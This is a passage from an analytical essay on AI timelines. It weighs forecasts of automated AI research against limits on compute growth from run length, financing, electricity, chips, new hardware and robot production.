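The AI Futures Project expects the feedback loop to take over soon. It revised its forecast in November 2026 after METR's report. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* implies that the project now gives at least a 50% chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below 50% but would be surprised if AI weren't close to that point by the end of 2028. The project's forecasts assume that AI will do more and more of the research and eventually become better than the best people at choosing which ideas to pursue.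 Tadepalli's model leaves out most of the effect of such superhuman judgement because it counts it only as a gain in efficiency.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who used to work on forecasts at Epoch AI, expects a much longer wait. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a conversation between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027.

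Erdil's forecast relies more on what has to grow alongside intelligence. According to Patel in *AGI is still 30 years away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected in 2025 to wait until at least 2045 and thought an intelligence explosion implausible. Besiroglu compared the idea to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", when farming, transport, law, finance and cities were also changing at the same time and mattered too. On this view, AI will transform the economy through many complementary improvements, and a surplus of automated researchers can't replace the others. Erdil's estimate of a 20% chance of an explosion within about two years is a large move from that position, so the events of 2026 evidently persuaded Erdil of part of the opposing case.

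The two sides mostly agree about the measured returns to research. Erdil and Besiroglu co-wrote the study from which Eth and Davidson took their estimates for chess, image recognition and the other fields. The two sides disagree about whether those returns would hold if AI labour grew a thousandfold while compute, data and the rest of the economy grew at something like their normal rates. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates show that the existing data can do little to settle this question.

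The shorter dates also require fast initial progress, and the evidence for that is incomplete. In the table above, closing the gap within about a year required an initial doubling in one month, more than seven times the worked example's pace. Even Anthropic's fourfold figure is lower than that, and it measures staff productivity rather than the speed of algorithmic progress. Hardware growth would help, and so would a rapid rise in AI's contribution, which the METR report gives some reason to expect.

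Outside forecasters were more cautious before the recent acceleration. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. If the worked example's growth tripled from 1.08 to 3.24 orders of magnitude a year, the millionfold gap would close in less than two years.

For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo could accept both predictions, so their coming true would do little to show who is right. A better test is how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. If that decline keeps speeding up through 2027 while companies' compute grows no faster than before, Erdil's 20% will look too low.

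## Limits on hardware growth and what new physical capabilities would change

Unless AI research starts to accelerate itself, the date of transformative AI depends heavily on how long companies can keep enlarging their training runs. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in the largest runs has grown 1.69-fold a year, the length of the runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth in computing power, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Spending accounts for most of this growth because extra chips and longer runs both cost money.

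### How long a training run can last

Longer runs will probably stop contributing first. A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date has to choose when to begin. An early start gives the run more time but commits it to older chips and methods. If hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, a run that lasts L years and ends on a fixed date has

effective compute ∝ L × e^(−gL)

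which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI uses yearly improvements of 1.35-fold for hardware and threefold for algorithms. Then g = ln(1.35 × 3) ≈ 1.40, and the best length is about 8.6 months. Run lengths have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and should reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If algorithms really improve tenfold a year, the limit is only 4.6 months.

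In the worked example, losing a factor of 1.4 reduces the growth of physical compute from fourfold to 2.9-fold a year and moves the date from 5.6 to 6.4 years away. Developers could make up the loss by buying chips faster.

### Money

So far, companies have been able to fund hardware growth. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) put the year's capital spending by the biggest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion, but this still didn't buy enough compute to meet demand.

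Lenders have also been willing to fund projects much larger than an AI company's revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom, which sells the chips, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that debt pays 5.75% interest, while a smaller portion that has no guarantee and is repaid last pays 8.5%. The arrangement makes borrowing easier, but it means a fall in demand for AI would hurt several large companies at once.

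The size of the whole industry is a harder limit. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, so part of OpenAI's growth came from taking a larger share. If the two companies start with a combined 20% and their share grows by a third each year, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only slightly faster than the total supply.

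The total supply of computing power can't grow fourfold a year for long. Chips deliver about 30% more computation per dollar each year, so fourfold growth in supply requires roughly threefold growth in spending. The industry's spending is approaching $1 trillion a year. Starting from that level in 2027, it would have to reach $29 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of what the world now produces in a year. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI first makes the economy grow dramatically faster.

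### Electricity, chips and building sites

OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI converts these figures to the equivalent of 100,000 and 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Compute therefore grew about fourfold a year while power capacity grew about threefold, with computation per watt improving about 1.34-fold a year. Five more years of threefold annual growth in power would bring OpenAI to about 460 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity consumption of the United States.

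A single training run can keep growing for longer because it uses only part of a company's chips. If training compute grows fourfold each year for five years from Grok 4, a run would reach 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That run would need about 14 gigawatts if it lasted nine months, used 40% of its chips' peak speed, and computation per watt kept improving at its past rate. OpenAI internally forecasts total capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027.

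The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current growth in computing power is technically feasible until around 2030, and reports disagreement about whether energy and data will force a change after that. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that there would be enough chips by 2030 for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a range of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. The worked example, which starts from Grok 4, needs a final training run of about 10³⁰ FLOP.

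Even if the world has enough electricity and chips, they may not be available in the same place. A site needs a large grid connection, permits and electrical equipment. Anthropic's programme uses five sites from several developers so that it can build in parallel. Local opponents who block a permit at one site mainly cause delay, but widespread refusals would limit total capacity. Memory is another constraint. Every AI chip needs fast memory that only a handful of companies make, so a shortage delays finished chips even if factories have spare processors. Tight supply raised the hourly price of renting an AI chip by about 30% in 2026.

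In 2025 Epoch AI expected compute growth to slow soon, because bigger projects take longer to build and investors would want returns before paying for the next step. Growth at the largest sites hasn't slowed yet. According to a June 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in one data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year.

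### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much slower growth in compute would delay AI that can complete long tasks. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithms improve by the same growth equation that economists use for the software feedback loop, but with E, the compute that a company uses for experiments, in place of research effort. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of algorithmic quality settles at λ/β, the return to research, times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments also take constant shares of a company's research compute, then

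growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's compute grew at steady rates until 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the horizon. A horizon that doubled every seven months would double every 14.

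The model rules out a software intelligence explosion by assuming that experiments are the only input to algorithmic progress, so a million automated researchers would add nothing without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and call the assumption contestable. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that there is a good chance compute wouldn't be such a bottleneck. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the equation and find that halving the growth of compute slows the horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%. But this result uses the growth of OpenAI's human staff, 1.6-fold a year, and an automated workforce could grow much faster.

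A test of whether ε is constant compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. If ε is constant, the horizon should rise with compute in a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests, and 95% after a correction for how the models balanced size and data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much compute lengthened the horizon about 2.8-fold. However, the line flattened somewhat at the top, and the test covered only two families.

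The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending plans, under which compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. AI then reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the flattening is real, the delays grow further, and even a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

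### A year later

Time horizons have since exceeded even the projection by Whitfill and colleagues that assumed uninterrupted growth in compute. At the old rate, the one-hour horizon of March 2025 would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours for that month, a level the old rate would have taken another 13 months to reach. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a month of work, about 167 hours, in the autumn of 2027.

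*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But even a 27-hour horizon divided by 2.3 is almost 12 hours, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The projected delays remain untested because the slowdown in compute hasn't happened. The closest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the capability scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though not because of faster growth in training compute. Compute growth didn't speed up to match, so a fixed ratio between it and the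 horizon's growth can't explain the jump.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that compute for experiments matters too, and that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Quadrupling labour alone speeds up progress 2.1-fold, while quadrupling both labour and compute speeds it up fourfold. Including the extra compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than 50%. I think this partly supports the approach of Whitfill and colleagues, who also counted all research compute, but their equation would need AI labour as a second input. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

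### How far computing is from physical limits

Physics leaves much more room than budgets or power grids do. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer that erases one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which its Rubin chips have recently begun to replace, perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to *Slowdown After 2028*. A version that draws 1,200 watts uses 4.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, enough to erase 170 million bits at the Landauer limit.

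The room for improvement depends on how many bits an operation has to erase. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers turns 32 bits into 16, so it must erase roughly 16, and the chip uses about ten million times the minimum energy for that. Ordinary circuits also erase many intermediate results. If they erase 1,000 bits per operation, the chip is about 170,000 times above the limit. At the 1.34-fold yearly improvement in OpenAI's data centres, closing the smaller gap would take about 41 years and the larger about 55. Conventional chips will become hard to improve well before then, because their signals have to stand out clearly from thermal noise and moving data along wires takes a lot of energy.

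Moravec made a similar calculation in 1976 and found that the PDP-10 operated at about 10⁻¹⁸ of the efficiency that physics allows. It drew 10 kilowatts to execute about a million instructions a second, or about a hundredth of a joule per instruction. A Blackwell chip uses about 20 billion times less energy per operation, although the comparison is slightly inexact because the PDP-10 figure is for instructions and the Blackwell figure is for multiplications.

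### New kinds of device

Several technologies could in principle replace or supplement conventional chips:

| Device | What it could improve | Maturity and main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Photonic (uses light) | Moving data between chips; multiplying matrices | Optical links are in wide use. Optical calculation is at the prototype stage, since it loses precision and needs conversion to and from electrical signals |
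| Superconducting | Speed and energy use of ordinary logic | Small circuits work, but they need cooling to about 4 kelvin and lack dense memory |
| Reversible (avoids erasing bits) | Energy use, possibly below Landauer's limit | Early test chips. They save the most energy when they run slowly, so the same work takes more chips |
| Neuromorphic (imitates neurons) | Energy use in tasks with sparse signals, such as sensing | Large research systems exist, but the leading AI models don't suit them |
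| Quantum | Special problems, such as simulating molecules | Early machines with limited error correction. No known method greatly speeds up the training of language models |

None of these new hardware technologies does much of the calculation in frontier AI. In May 2026 Epoch AI wrote that the five best-equipped developers' compute was mostly Nvidia processors, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips, all of which are conventional silicon. Photonic links are the most likely to help soon, because they remove a bottleneck in existing computers without replacing the processors.

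Moravec's list of coming devices shows the risk of relying on any one candidate. He rated integrated injection logic, a type of circuit then new, as 100 times as efficient as the standard circuits of 1976, and CMOS, which nearly every AI chip now uses, as only twice as efficient. He also expected magnetic bubbles to provide mass storage, but hard disks and semiconductor memory displaced them within about a decade. He was right about optical communication and about stacking circuits in three dimensions. His "favorite fantasies" included circuits made from magnetic monopoles, particles that nobody has found. Computing kept getting cheaper anyway, mostly because engineers went on shrinking ordinary silicon transistors.

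Moravec's figures imply that a gate made from Josephson junctions, which are superconducting switches, used about 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, or 10⁻¹⁶ with refrigeration. That was 100,000 times less energy than a standard gate of the time used, but modern silicon gates use roughly as little. A new device has to beat the conventional chips on sale when it is ready, and those may have improved since it was first demonstrated in a laboratory.

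A device that made computation a thousand times cheaper would remove three of the six orders of magnitude in the worked example, saving 3 / 1.08 ≈ 2.8 years. To save that much, it would have to be in mass production within the remaining 2.8 years and speed up every part of a training run. As with faster matrix multiplication, a device that left a tenth of the work untouched would make training only about ten times as fast, reducing the saving to 0.9 years.

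### Robots, laboratories and factories

Physical capability can also mean the ability to change things outside a computer. Many of AI's potential transformative effects depend on experiments and construction. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however well the AI designed the drug, and a factory planned by AI still has to be built before it can produce anything.

An Epoch AI essay argues for multi-decade timelines partly because of this kind of bottleneck. It forecasts full automation of remote work in about a decade if current economic trends continue, and predicts that a shortage of experimental compute and real-world data will prevent a sudden acceleration.

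Some argue that AI would also speed up physical work. Suppose a project needs two years of design, three of experiments and five of construction. If AI makes the design instant and changes nothing else, the project still takes eight years. If AI also halves the other two stages, by choosing better experiments, running more of them at once and organising the building work, it takes four. AI may also make some experiments unnecessary. AlphaFold 2 can often spare biologists months of laboratory work on a protein's structure, though only because it was trained on the results of earlier laboratory work.

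Robot production gives a sense of how long the physical part might take. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd estimates that a humanoid robot costs about $100,000 and that perhaps 10,000 are made a year. If the cost falls 20% with each doubling of production, as it did for solar energy, a robot would cost about $11,000 after ten doublings. Todd found rates between 5% and 40% in other industries, and at 5% the robot would still cost about $60,000 after the same ten doublings.

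Manufacturers could already build many more humanoid robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* counts a humanoid as roughly four industrial robot arms' worth of components. Companies installed about 500,000 industrial robots worldwide in 2023, so the same volume of parts would make about 125,000 humanoids. Melonee Wise, a former executive at the robot maker Agility Robotics, considered weak demand the bigger problem.

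Better AI could remove that problem. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) assume that robots can do most manual work at a fraction of a person's cost, and expect almost unlimited demand for them. Factory capacity would then be the constraint, because companies can't copy robots the way they copy software. If production doubled every year from 10,000 robots a year, it would take ten years to reach 10 million a year. If it tripled every year, as OpenAI's data-centre power did in 2024 and 2025, it would take 6.3 years.

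The data-centre boom is good evidence that companies can build physical things very quickly when they expect large profits, but it began from a small base and could use existing chip factories. METR reported no sign of significant bottlenecks ahead at Anthropic. However, Anthropic's research happens on computers, so that finding is weak evidence of how fast a chemistry laboratory or a car factory could speed up.

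### The worked example with physical limits

If budgets and run lengths stopped growing, better chips would still increase compute roughly 1.5-fold a year. If algorithms also kept improving threefold a year, the millionfold gap would close in 6 / (log₁₀ 1.5 + log₁₀ 3) ≈ 9.2 years. It would take 19 years if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute growth, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues.

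| Assumption | Years |
|---|---|
| Original worked example | 5.6 |
| Run lengths stop growing | 6.4 |
| Hardware grows ×4 for three years, then ×1.5 | 7.2 |
| Hardware grows ×1.5 throughout | 9.2 |
| The same, with algorithms slowing in proportion | 19 |
| Early device worth a factor of 1,000 | 2.8 |
| The same device, with other hardware growth at ×1.5 | 4.6 |
| Original example plus five years of physical work | 10.6 |
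| Early device plus five years of physical work | 7.8 |

The thousandfold device saves 4.6 years when other hardware grows slowly, compared with 2.8 when it grows fast. Neither the device nor faster compute growth shortens the five years of physical work, an invented figure that could be much smaller or larger. If companies began building robots and laboratories two years before the AI was ready, the effects in the original example would arrive after 8.6 years instead of 10.6, but the companies would have to pay for the robots and laboratories before knowing whether the AI would work.
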